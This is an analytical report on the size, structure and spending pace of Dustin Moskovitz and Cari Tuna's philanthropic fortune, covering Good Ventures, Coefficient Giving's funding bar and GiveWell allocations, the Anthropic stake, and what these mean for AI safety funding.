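# The Good Ventures Fortune: Its Size, How Fast It Is Being Spent, and What That Means for AI Safety Funding

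## Who owns the money, who directs it, and what was promised

Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. The couple intend to give away nearly all of their fortune in their lifetimes. They rely on Coefficient Giving for most of their grants. They co-founded this research and grantmaking organisation, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Global health has received more of the money than any other cause, but the couple also fund AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of nonprofits in that much smaller field, according to a New York Times story that Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Many AI safety groups therefore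 have a direct interest in the size of the fortune and how quickly the couple spend it.

### The couple and the source of the fortune

Moskovitz studied economics at Harvard until he joined Facebook full time in 2004, according to Coefficient Giving's biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*. He left in late 2008 to start Asana, which sells software for coordinating teamwork, and ran it until 2025. His fortune began with his Facebook shares, which he kept after leaving. Fortune's *Charity on a grand scale* (2011) put his stake at 6% before the company went public. Asana shares and an early investment in the AI developer Anthropic added to his fortune.

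Tuna took the lead in working out how to give the money away. She quit her newspaper job in 2010, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), and interviewed hundreds of people in health, science and education. Most of them told the couple to follow their passions. Moskovitz and Tuna recall in *Our Story* that this "didn't get us very far", and that the turning point was a talk with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Karnofsky told them about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that iodised salt easily prevents, and they began to wonder how many similar problems existed.

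They founded Good Ventures in 2011. A year later, Karnofsky (2012) announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organisations would "act as a single team" when looking for grants, while each kept full authority over its own money. Open Philanthropy grew out of that joint work. GiveWell stayed separate, and a large part of the couple's giving still goes to its global health recommendations.

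### The path of a dollar

The money normally starts in the couple's personal holdings, and they move it into a charitable vehicle, usually one under the Good Ventures name. Staff at Coefficient Giving investigate a possible grant and recommend it, and the vehicle then pays the grantee. In global health, GiveWell often picks the project first, as it did with the $62.6 million that reached Malaria Consortium, a charity, in 2026 for mosquito nets in four Nigerian states. This process is about to change for some of the money. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving will give its new malaria funding to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself.

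The fortune is spread across several vehicles. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* lists a private foundation and a for-profit investment company, both from 2012; the company donates its net earnings to the foundation. There is also a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity (here the Silicon Valley Community Foundation) from which the donor recommends grants. The couple transferred their Anthropic stake to a separate nonprofit in early 2025, and their spokesman declined to tell the Times which one.

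According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the grants it recommends may come from the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, its own public charity or its "social welfare" arm, a type of US nonprofit with more freedom to lobby. Most of its staff work for two other entities that make no grants. Because the payer varies, no single tax filing covers all the grants people call "Coefficient Giving grants".

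Good Ventures has no employees. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organization as the foundation's "outsourced foundation staff". The two organizations are closely linked through their boards. Tuna chairs the four-person board that governs Coefficient Giving's main company, and the other members are Moskovitz, chief executive Alexander Berger and GiveWell's head, Elie Hassenfeld. The couple also hold two of the three seats on the foundation's board.

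It is less clear from outside how the couple and the staff divide the decisions. The couple seem to lead on pace, since Reid attributes the faster giving of 2026 mainly to their wishes. The staff have had considerable freedom to choose causes. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview Stanford PACS published in 2026, Tuna said that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health and that she did not fully feel her colleagues' urgency about AI. She still funded the AI work from 2015 on because she trusted the people closest to it.

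### Three figures that are easy to confuse

The couple's personal wealth, the foundation's assets and Coefficient Giving's yearly total measure different things, but press reports often conflate them. The business press usually leads with the couple's wealth. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025), for example, describes a "$20 billion fortune". The foundation is much smaller, with assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, according to tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. In the year to that date it received $801 million in contributions and disbursed $377 million to charity. The $801 million moved from the couple to their own foundation, so counting it as giving would mean counting the same dollars again when they reach a grantee.

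Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason* ranks Moskovitz's estimated net worth at the end of 2017, $14.3 billion, against the assets of the Ford Foundation and other institutions. The Good Ventures Foundation held about $1.5 billion in mid-2018, roughly a tenth of that. The comparison makes sense as a guide to what the couple might one day give, but the foundation did not have assets of that size.

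The foundation's filings don't record everything the couple give. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, but the foundation disbursed about $340 million in each of the two fiscal years that overlap with 2022. Some of the gap is timing, since a grantee may receive its money over several years, but the other vehicles must account for part of it. An earlier public charity, called Good Ventures, also filed separately until it closed in 2018, and its returns are in ProPublica's *Good Ventures*.

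All the couple's future giving must come from their personal wealth and whatever their foundations and other nonprofit vehicles already hold. This total, the *asset base*, is the useful figure for measuring how much of the fortune is available for future grants.

For years, nearly all the money Coefficient Giving directed was the couple's, so its total approximated their own giving. It no longer does. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name together with a push to serve many donors, and turned its former programmes into funds that others can join. It had already directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. In his letter on 2025, Berger put the outside money at over $200 million, out of a total of more than $1 billion. Counting the whole 2025 total as the couple's giving therefore overstates what they gave by about a quarter.

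The reorganisation also changed how some AI-related work is classified. Open Philanthropy had one programme for risks from advanced AI and another, "capacity building", that developed talent and institutions for work on several global catastrophic risks, including AI. According to a question-and-answer post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, the second programme's work now falls partly under the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and partly under a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The team and its tasks did not change. A jump in reported AI spending after November 2025 may therefore be partly due to this reclassification.

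### How the promise changed

The couple's first public commitment was loose. In 2010 they signed the Giving Pledge, a campaign that Warren Buffett, Melinda French Gates and Bill Gates had founded that year to persuade billionaires to give most of their wealth to charity. Moskovitz (2010), in *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*, called his Facebook money a tool for bringing benefit to the world and promised to donate "with both urgency and mindfulness", but he named no cause, amount or date. Under the rules in Giving Pledge's *Frequently asked questions*, signatories can keep the promise in life or through their wills, and the organisation does not police them. A 2024 version of the same page described the pledge as "a moral commitment – not a legally binding one". Moskovitz is one of the largest Democratic donors in the United States, and his political donations reduce the fortune without counting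 towards the pledge.

By June 2012, according to Karnofsky, the couple aimed to give "the majority of their net worth within their lifetimes". In late 2015, Good Ventures' *Giving Now vs. Later* changed "majority" to "vast majority" and added that they would not leave an endowment. In 2023, shortly after a fall in the stock market forced Open Philanthropy to cut its plans, Berger wrote in a footnote that its main donors still intended to give away "virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes".

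The 2025 announcement went back to "vast majority", while in their own letter the couple promise to carry on "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". The differences among these later phrases probably mean little. The change from the "majority" of 2010 and 2012 is important because, on a $20 billion fortune, a majority could be just over $10 billion, while "virtually all" would be close to $20 billion.

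The promise sets an end point but does not commit the couple to any cause. They could move all their AI safety funding to malaria tomorrow and still keep their word, so the AI share depends on their judgement and their advisers'. The promise is not legally binding, but where the money is held can impose some legal limits. Money in a US private foundation cannot go back to its donors, and the foundation must pay out at least 5% of its assets a year. Personal wealth carries neither restriction. In 2015, when most of the money was still in the couple's own names, Good Ventures noted that the 5% rule had little direct effect on them. By 2024 the foundation held $7.94 billion, so much more of the money was subject to these rules.

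### What "spend-down" means

The promise also leaves open how quickly the money will be given away before the end point. The *spending rate* is one year's giving divided by the asset base at the start of that year. A permanent endowment keeps this rate at or below its investment return to preserve the principal. In a *spend-down*, the owners give the money away until little is left, which requires a rate above the return. How far above depends on when they want to finish.

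Suppose a donor has $10 billion that earns 5% a year after inflation, and gives the same amount at the end of every year.

| How long the money lasts | Giving per year | Spending rate in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Forever (endowment) | $500 million | 5.0% |
| 40 years | $583 million | 5.8% |
| 20 years | $802 million | 8.0% |
| 10 years | $1,295 million | 13.0% |

Spending a constant $802 million a year takes a larger share of the fortune as it shrinks. Halfway through the twenty-year plan, $6.2 billion remains, and the annual spending rate has reached 13%.

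Moskovitz is 42 and Tuna about a year younger, so forty years is a reasonable guess at the time they have left. The forty-year row shows that they could keep their promise to give the money away "within their lifetimes" while giving only slightly more each year than an endowment would. For some years Good Ventures budgeted at the endowment level. The 2015 post capped giving at 5% of available capital, partly because the couple could expect a real return of about 5%, so the fortune would stay roughly constant while their advisers learned the work. The plan was to reach "peak giving" later, at a rate that would use up the full amount within their lifetimes.

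Tuna's 2026 interview suggests that she and Dustin Moskovitz are nearly giving fast enough to spend down their fortune. She said Coefficient Giving had been able to take on other donors "as Dustin and I approach a spend-down rate", whereas in the early years its staff had been busy building the capacity to give away the couple's own money. She also spoke of trying to "move faster to spend down our resources". She gave neither a percentage nor a finishing date, and without a date, "spend-down rate" could describe almost any row after the first in the table.

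Coefficient Giving has not named a spending path either. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) attributes this to the "extremely volatile assets" behind much of Coefficient Giving's expected future funding, which make the best path very hard to predict. Outsiders can't check Tuna's remark without knowing the asset base, and Coefficient Giving publishes only changes in what it calls Good Ventures' "available assets", not their total value.

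## How large the fortune is and why it rises and falls

The couple probably have about $24 billion to $30 billion left to give away. This rough total combines press estimates from November 2025 with the value of their Anthropic stake at the share price a year later. Forbes gave the clearest breakdown in November 2025, estimating Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's assets at about $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds. Coacci used $10 billion for his personal fortune that month. Forbes valued the Anthropic stake at only $500 million, but Anthropic has since gone public at a value of more than $1 trillion.

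| Part of the asset base | Rough value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Asana shares | $1.6 billion | 121 million shares at the November 2025 price |
| Meta shares and other personal investments | $9.4 billion | Forbes's $11 billion, less the Asana shares |
| Good Ventures Foundation | $10 billion | Forbes, November 2025 |
| Donor-advised funds | Unknown | No published figure |
| Anthropic stake | $3 billion to $9 billion | Forbes's $500 million, scaled up to the share price of 20 November 2026 |

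The sum ignores a year of movements in the other investments, and also what the couple gave away in 2026.

### Meta and Asana shares

Moskovitz once owned about 6% of Facebook and has sold or given away much of that stake. Bloomberg's 2024 profile put the remainder at 32 million shares, or about 1% of Facebook's parent company, Meta. Bloomberg took that number from Meta's 2021 proxy statement, a shareholder document that lists large holdings. Its number for Asana, 121 million shares or about half of the company, came from the 2024 proxy statement.

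The next table shows what those two blocks of shares would have been worth at different times, using rounded closing prices.

| | 2021 peak | End of 2021 | 2022 low | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta share price | $382 | $336 | $89 | $630 |
| 32 million Meta shares | $12.2 billion | $10.8 billion | $2.8 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Asana share price | $140 | $75 | $13 | $13 |
| 121 million Asana shares | $16.9 billion | $9.1 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

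Moskovitz's holdings changed over this period. He bought more Asana shares after the 2021 peak, so the early Asana figures are too high, and he has probably sold or given away some of his Meta shares since 2021. But share prices alone explain much of the rise and fall in his fortune. Meta has risen far above its old peak, while Asana lost about 90% of its value and has not recovered.

A stock's effect on the whole fortune is the percentage change in its price multiplied by its share of the total. By Forbes's figures, the couple had about $21 billion in November 2025, excluding the Anthropic stake, and at most $9.4 billion of that was in Meta shares. If they held the full $9.4 billion in Meta and its price halved, they would lose $4.7 billion, or 22% of the total. If Asana's price halved, they would lose $0.8 billion, or 4%.

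Losses like this can happen in a day. When Meta fell 26% one Thursday in February 2022, Bloomberg estimated that Moskovitz lost $3.1 billion. If all of that loss came from Meta, Bloomberg must have assumed he held about $12 billion of its shares before the drop.

Many people at the time assumed the fortune was mostly Meta stock. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2022 that Meta was a smaller part of the couple's portfolio than some seemed to think. Later evidence supports him. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) reported that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half over 2022, and that Meta caused much of the volatility "but by no means all" of it. Meta's price fell by more than 60% that year, according to Bloomberg, so Meta alone could have halved the total only if it had made up about four-fifths of the portfolio.

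By March 2024, Meta's share price was four times its level at the end of 2022 and nearly 50% above its level at the end of 2021. Yet available assets were still about 25% lower than at the end of 2021. One reason is that Moskovitz had been gradually selling his Meta shares, as Berger noted, so he missed part of the rebound. Another is probably Asana, whose shares were still about 80% below their price at the end of 2021.

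### The foundation's assets

Good Ventures Foundation must file a public tax return every year, so its assets are the best-documented part of the fortune. The figures below come from the returns that ProPublica collects. The investment result is calculated from them as the change in net assets, minus contributions, plus expenses.

| Year to June | Contributions received ($ million) | Investment result ($ million) | Total assets at year end ($ million) |
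|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 29 | −1 | 27 |
| 2014 | 225 | 15 | 261 |
| 2015 | 226 | 15 | 491 |
| 2016 | 253 | 16 | 739 |
| 2017 | 279 | 77 | 1,015 |
| 2018 | 403 | 109 | 1,480 |
| 2019 | 552 | 197 | 2,114 |
| 2020 | 1,017 | 369 | 3,336 |
| 2021 | 270 | 964 | 4,384 |
| 2022 | 170 | −198 | 4,001 |
| 2023 | 1,911 | 314 | 5,864 |
| 2024 | 801 | 1,688 | 7,936 |

Over these twelve years the foundation received $6.1 billion in contributions, made about $3.6 billion on its investments, and paid out $1.6 billion to charity. It has therefore grown mostly because the couple moved money into it much faster than it gave money away. Those transfers do not make the fortune as a whole any larger.

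The foundation also seems to have diversified well beyond Meta. In the year to June 2022, Meta lost more than half its value, but the foundation lost only about 5% on its investments. Some other technology founders took much more risk with their charitable money. Bloomberg found that Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, had put 99.9% of his foundation's money in Nvidia shares, which then fell by more than 40% in 2022.

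Kindora, a fundraising database, gives the foundation's assets as $10.1 billion, about $2.2 billion more than the figure in the latest tax return on ProPublica. The two figures may use different accounting methods, since a foundation can record an investment at what it paid (book value) or at what it would sell for today (market value). They may also come from different years.

Accounting is unlikely to be the answer, because the figures on ProPublica already follow the market. If the foundation recorded its investments at cost, its net assets would change each year by its income minus its expenses. In the year to June 2022, its income exceeded its expenses by $221 million, but its net assets fell by $433 million. Most of that $654 million difference must come from a fall in the price of investments that the foundation still held.

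The years do differ. Kindora's figure is most likely for the year that ended in June 2025, although Kindora labels it "fiscal year 2026". The grants that it lists under 2026 include money for the winter 2024–25 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and loans to organisations that were waiting for payments from USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration began to dismantle in January 2025. The label may come from the filing date, since the foundation could file its tax return for that year as late as May 2026. A June 2025 date would also fit Forbes's estimate of about $10 billion in November 2025.

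### Why Forbes and Bloomberg disagree

In November 2022 Karnofsky complained that public reports of Moskovitz and Tuna's net worth substantially understated what Open Philanthropy could draw on, partly because they left out money already in foundations. Moskovitz replied on Twitter that Bloomberg's number looked pretty close but left out about $3 billion of foundation assets. He added that Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's.

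The foundation had reported $4.0 billion in assets that June, so Bloomberg had probably counted little or none of it. Leaving out foundation assets is reasonable for a list of rich people, but the lists become a worse guide to the couple's future giving as more of the money moves into the foundation.

Bloomberg's and Forbes's estimates of Moskovitz's fortune have stayed far apart. Bloomberg put it at $23.8 billion in 2024, and Forbes put it at $11 billion in late 2025, even though Meta's share price had risen in between. They must disagree about how many Meta shares he still has. The 32 million shares Bloomberg attributes to him would be worth $20 billion at the November 2025 price, nearly twice Forbes's estimate of his whole fortune. For Forbes's estimate to be right, he could own at most 15 million.

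Forbes is probably closer on this point, because Bloomberg's count dates from 2021 and Moskovitz has been selling. He may also have given shares away. The foundation received $2.9 billion in the three years to June 2024, and wealthy donors often give shares that have gone up in value because they can deduct the gift and avoid capital gains tax. If some of those gifts were Meta shares, adding Bloomberg's figure to the foundation's assets would count them twice, so the mid-2024 sum of almost $32 billion is likely too high.

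Forbes's total may also be wrong. In 2022 Moskovitz thought its estimate was far too low, and Forbes may still be missing private investments that outsiders can't see. Bloomberg has to guess at these too. Its 2024 total was several billion dollars more than his Meta and Asana shares were worth, and the difference depends on assumptions about what he did with his past proceeds. He has never disclosed how much Facebook stock he sold before the company went public in 2012. Until Asana listed its shares in 2020, Bloomberg assumed that he owned a quarter of it.

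### An index of available assets

Coefficient Giving knows much more about the couple's finances than either publication does, and it has published percentage changes in available assets. The index below chains those changes together, but Coefficient Giving has not published such an index itself.

| Date | Available assets (end of 2021 = 100) | Published change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 100 | Starting point |
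| End of 2022 | About 50 | Down by roughly half over the year |
| March 2024 | About 75 | Half of the loss recovered |
| December 2025 | Between 100 and 112 | Up roughly 50% since the end of 2023 |

The first three rows come from Berger, and the last comes from Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Adding 50% to 75 gives about 112, but Berger's 75 is for March 2024, while the 50% growth is counted from the end of 2023. Meta's share price rose by about 40% between those dates, so available assets at the end of 2023 were probably somewhat below 75. If they were 68, for example, the December 2025 figure would be 102.

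Either way, by late 2025 the couple had recovered their 2022 losses in dollar terms. They had also given away hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the meantime, so their investments did better than the index. But US consumer prices rose by about 16% over those four years, so the money would probably have bought slightly less than at the end of 2021.

Forbes's estimate lets us convert the index into dollars. If its $21 billion figure for November 2025 corresponds to the last row, the couple had about $19 billion to $21 billion at the end of 2021 and only about $10 billion a year later, after the fall that made Open Philanthropy cut its plans. This assumes that "available assets" covers the same money as Forbes's total, which Coefficient Giving has never confirmed.

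There is no percentage for 2026. When Coefficient Giving announced a sharp increase in giving in July, it wrote only that its expectations of future funding had "shifted a lot in just a few months". It was counting on other donors as well as Good Ventures, so the remark does not show how much the couple's own assets had grown.

### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz and Tuna were worried about AI well before they invested in it. Their foundation donated $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and because it was a donation, they own no part of OpenAI. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. Several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. According to Forbes, Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He also became a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote.

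The couple moved their shares to the undisclosed nonprofit in early 2025, almost two years before Anthropic went public. Their spokesman told the Times that they did not want to profit personally from selling the stock. Tuna told Forbes that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The shares are no longer part of the couple's personal wealth, but they remain in the asset base as long as the nonprofit spends the money on causes that the couple choose.

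Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It sold the shares at $83 each. They closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and fell to $88.91 the next day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Journalists gave different figures for Anthropic's value when it went public. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used the closing price to value it at $1.3 trillion, while Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, gave its value at debut as $1.5 trillion. The higher figure may include stock that employees have yet to receive or reflect a higher price earlier in the day.

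"Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing," Moskovitz said in a statement to the Times, which Matrice Jacobine excerpted. He said that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety and that AI was moving too fast.

The Times wrote that the stake would be worth "billions of dollars" but gave no figure. We can make a rough calculation from Forbes's earlier estimate of $500 million, although Forbes did not explain which valuation of Anthropic it had used. Private investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion that September. On Bhuiyan's basis, it was worth about $1.2 trillion at the close on 20 November 2026. The $500 million would therefore have grown about 6.5 times, to $3.3 billion, if Forbes had used the September valuation, or almost 20 times, to $9.8 billion, if it had used the March one.

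Both results are too high, because Anthropic has issued new shares and each older share now represents a smaller part of the company. The listing and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion, according to Zinner, and the new shares make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Accounting for them lowers the range to about $3 billion to $9 billion, and accounting for earlier private rounds would lower it further. The stake made up about 2% of the couple's asset base in November 2025 and could now make up between an eighth and nearly a third.

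This range depends on Forbes's estimate being sound and on the nonprofit having kept all the shares. Neither is certain, because the couple have not disclosed how much they invested or how many shares they received, and the nonprofit could have sold some to private buyers before the listing. The nonprofit may also be unable to sell now. Pollard reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, but it isn't public whether a similar restriction applies to the nonprofit.

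Until the nonprofit sells its shares, their value will keep moving with the share price. The 8% fall on the second day of trading would have reduced that value by between about $270 million and $800 million. The upper figure is about twice what Good Ventures Foundation paid out in the year to June 2024.

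## How the yearly spending is decided

The couple and their advisers have to turn a fortune of uncertain size into a budget for each year. If a fund of A dollars earns a return of r a year after inflation, the owner can use it up in exactly T years by spending the same amount each year:

annual spending = A × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

The top of the fraction is one year's return, which is all an endowment can spend. The bottom is less than one and shrinks as the deadline gets closer, so a shorter deadline means more spending. The table assumes a 5% return. One column uses the roughly $20 billion the couple had in late 2025, and the other two use the low and high ends of the current estimate.

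| How long the money lasts | $20 billion | $24 billion | $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | $1.0 billion a year | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 40 years | $1.17 billion | $1.40 billion | $1.75 billion |
| 20 years | $1.60 billion | $1.93 billion | $2.41 billion |
| 10 years | $2.59 billion | $3.11 billion | $3.89 billion |

About $800 million of the money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 came from the couple. If their fortune was $20 billion and earned 5% that year, they earned $1 billion, more than they gave, so they were not yet spending it down.

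Early that year, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) had described Good Ventures as "approaching the level of spending" that would let the couple spend down their fortune in their lifetimes. Whether $800 million a year is close to that level depends on their investment return. At a 3% return, spending that amount each year would use up $20 billion in about 47 years. At 7%, they would need to spend $1.5 billion a year to use it up in 40 years.

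### The 5% payout rule

Private foundations are legally required to pay out 5% of their assets each year, which sets a minimum on spending from the part of the fortune held by Good Ventures Foundation. The foundation held about $6.9 billion on average in the year to June 2024, so its minimum was about $345 million. It paid out $377 million, slightly more than required.

With assets of $10 billion, the foundation would have to spend at least about $500 million a year. That is about 2% of the whole fortune, well below the likely return, so the couple could follow the rule forever and still get richer. The rule does not apply to personal wealth or donor-advised funds. Whether it covers the Anthropic stake depends on what kind of nonprofit holds the shares.

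The 5% figure for the couple's early cap on giving came partly from this rule. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) explained that a budget below 5% would be fairly low by the standards of major foundations.

### How Coefficient Giving sets the funding bar

To decide how much to spend above the legal minimum, Coefficient Giving's staff start from a forecast of how much money they will eventually have to give. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, described what they would do with perfect knowledge. They would list every grant they could make over the next 50 years, rank the grants by good done per dollar, and fund them from the top until the money ran out. The last grant they could afford would set the funding bar for all the others. With more money, they could fund grants further down the list,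 so the bar would be lower.

Nobody has such a list, so the staff simulate one. In a November 2021 post, Open Philanthropy reported that it should spend about 9% of its remaining assets each year on opportunities like GiveWell's top charities if it spends down over about 50 years. Equal yearly payments over 50 years would start at 5.5% of assets, assuming a 5% return. The 9% rule therefore moves much of the giving into the early decades, and the yearly amount shrinks over time. Open Philanthropy suspected this decline might be a flaw in the model.

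The staff express the bar as a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. They assume that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500. Cash transfers to very poor households score very roughly 100x on this scale. For health grants, the staff value a year of healthy life at $100,000. A health grant therefore reaches 1,000x if it adds a healthy year for every $100 spent, and 2,000x if it adds one for every $50.

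Until 2021 they valued a healthy year of life at $50,000, so a grant had to add one for every $50 spent to meet the "1,000x" bar of 2019. Meeting a 2,000x bar now requires the same result.

The bar applies to global health and wellbeing, and Open Philanthropy did not try to score work on the far future in the same units. But the two sides compete for money. The bar rose from 1,100x–1,200x in July 2022 to about 2,100x in October 2023. Berger and Oehlsen gave three causes in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations*. Available assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. The staff also planned to spend less on global health than they had expected, partly because they had found more to fund in global catastrophic risks. Finally, they had found better grants in new areas such as air quality and aid policy.

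The fall in assets can explain only a small part of the rise in the bar. In Open Philanthropy's 2021 model, doubling the funding for GiveWell's charities makes the last dollar 23% less effective. On the same curve, losing a third of the funding would raise the bar by only 16%. If the last dollar instead lost half its value with each doubling, the same loss would raise the bar by 50%. The other two causes probably explain most of the rise.

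All these numbers are rough. In 2021, Open Philanthropy was not confident that its bar was within a factor of two of the right value.

### GiveWell's changing allocation

GiveWell's allocation changes much more than the rest of the budget. Berger and Favaloro explained why with two imaginary charities. One distributes mosquito nets and scores 1,100x on its first $10 million and 1,000x on the next, because it can hand out similar nets in a similar place. The other researches malaria treatments and scores 2,000x on its first $10 million but only 500x on the next, because it can't find enough good scientists. If the funding bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, the net charity loses half its funding and the research charity loses nothing.

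Open Philanthropy also promised budgets to its own programme officers years ahead. According to Berger and Oehlsen, such promises covered about 75% of its projected in-house spending on global health and wellbeing for 2024. GiveWell's allocation was easier to cut or raise than these budgets.

| Announced | Allocation to GiveWell's recommendations | Funding bar |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $300 million for 2021; tentatively $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023 | About 1,000x |
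| July 2022 | $350 million for 2022 | 1,100x–1,200x |
| October 2023 | $300 million for 2023–25 | About 2,100x |
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | About 2,000x |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026 | About 1,000x |
| November 2026 | $1.5 billion for 2027, plus $2 billion for malaria over 2027–28 | No new figure |

*2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) announced the tentative $500 million for GiveWell when the market was near its peak. By the following July, available assets had fallen about 40%. That drop alone would have meant cutting GiveWell's planned money by more than 40%, but the staff cut it by only 30% because GiveWell was finding more good grants than they had expected.

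The change of plan still did some harm. Berger felt partly responsible for GiveWell's funding gap that year, because news of the $500 million had led some donors to hold back. The cut was also one reason GiveWell lowered the projections in its *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021).

In 2023 Berger and Oehlsen warned that the new $300 million might be Open Philanthropy's last large commitment to GiveWell. They thought GiveWell's weakest grants might fall slightly below the new funding bar. Two years later the staff renewed the funding early. Assets had grown, and the staff had also changed how they converted GiveWell's estimates into their own units. After the two organisations compared a new sample of each other's grants, Coefficient Giving concluded that GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% better than under the old conversion.

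Coefficient Giving halved its bar for grants to 1,000x alongside the July 2026 increase. GiveWell measures its grants against cash transfers, and Coefficient Giving estimated that the new bar equaled about 4.5 times cash on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell's own threshold was 6 times cash, so its weakest grants looked about a third better than the weakest Coefficient Giving would now accept. This was a reason to send GiveWell more money.

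The 2021 curve fits GiveWell's recent growth and lower threshold surprisingly well. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). On that curve, growth to $1 billion should lower GiveWell's threshold from 8 times cash to just under 6, and GiveWell lowered it to 6.

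GiveWell would have to give away about $2.2 billion a year to bring the threshold down to 4.5. November's commitments total $2.5 billion for 2027 if GiveWell spends half of the malaria money that year. The November increase therefore seems to be roughly what the July bar already implied, though Coefficient Giving has not published this calculation.

In July, Coefficient Giving called its increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". But its November commitments run through 2028 and bring the three-year total to $4.5 billion, so the surge is lasting longer than the July description suggested. Coefficient Giving also pays out much of the money later than the headlines suggest. Reid reported that by 30 November it had funded only $373.4 million of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

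### Total giving since 2021

The GiveWell cuts were part of a larger change of plan. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger aimed to double Open Philanthropy's total grants in 2022 and triple them by 2025.

| Year | Total directed, all donors | Level implied by the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over $400 million | Starting point |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | About $800 million |
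| 2023 | Over $700 million (forecast) | No target |
| 2024 | Over $650 million | No target |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | About $1.2 billion |

The 2023 figure is what Berger expected early that year, when he also dropped the targets for 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figure comes from an encyclopedia article, *Coefficient Giving*, and is consistent with the growth of over 50% that Berger reported for 2025 in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). By 2025 the organisation had come fairly close to tripling its giving, but only with other donors' help, as the couple's own giving had roughly doubled.

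These totals can hide large changes in the share of the fortune spent each year. In 2022, Good Ventures funded $650 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, about 3% of what the couple had before that year's crash. In 2023, it funded $575 million, nearly 6% of the roughly $10 billion they had left. The share rose mainly because the fortune had shrunk.

### The case for waiting

A dollar invested at 5% a year becomes $2.65 in 20 years and could then pay for more good. In a 2021 post, Open Philanthropy gave two reasons to doubt that waiting does more good. The first is that the world is getting better, so the best opportunities to help are disappearing. The second is that donors who must finish giving within their lifetimes will have to spend saved money quickly later on, which pushes them towards weaker grants.

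In *Should Good Ventures focus on current giving opportunities*, a 2016 essay, a former GiveWell employee estimated that giving now had about four times the expected value of giving later, even without counting futures in which nobody is poor any more. The writer acknowledged that the exercise was "a little silly".

In 2023, Open Philanthropy held money back by turning down global health grants below about 2,100x. By July 2026 it was accepting them at 1,000x. Available assets grew by about 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, even after two years of giving, so each dollar saved had become at least $1.50. Spending $1.50 at 1,000x does as much good as spending $1 at 1,500x would have done in 2023. Open Philanthropy was therefore probably wrong to turn down grants that scored well above 1,500x and right to turn down those that scored well below it. The staff could not have known in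 2023 that the bar would fall so far.

The couple's advisers also expected to learn how to give better. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, asked how much good the couple's "last dollar" would do when they spent it. He imagined four ways a much better use for billions of dollars might turn up, including a more urgent need to reduce risks from AI. If each had an independent 10% chance of happening, and would make the last dollar do five times as much good as a dollar given to GiveWell's charities, the chance of at least one happening would be 34%. That alone would make the last dollar do about 1.7 times as much good, on average, as a dollar given in 2016.

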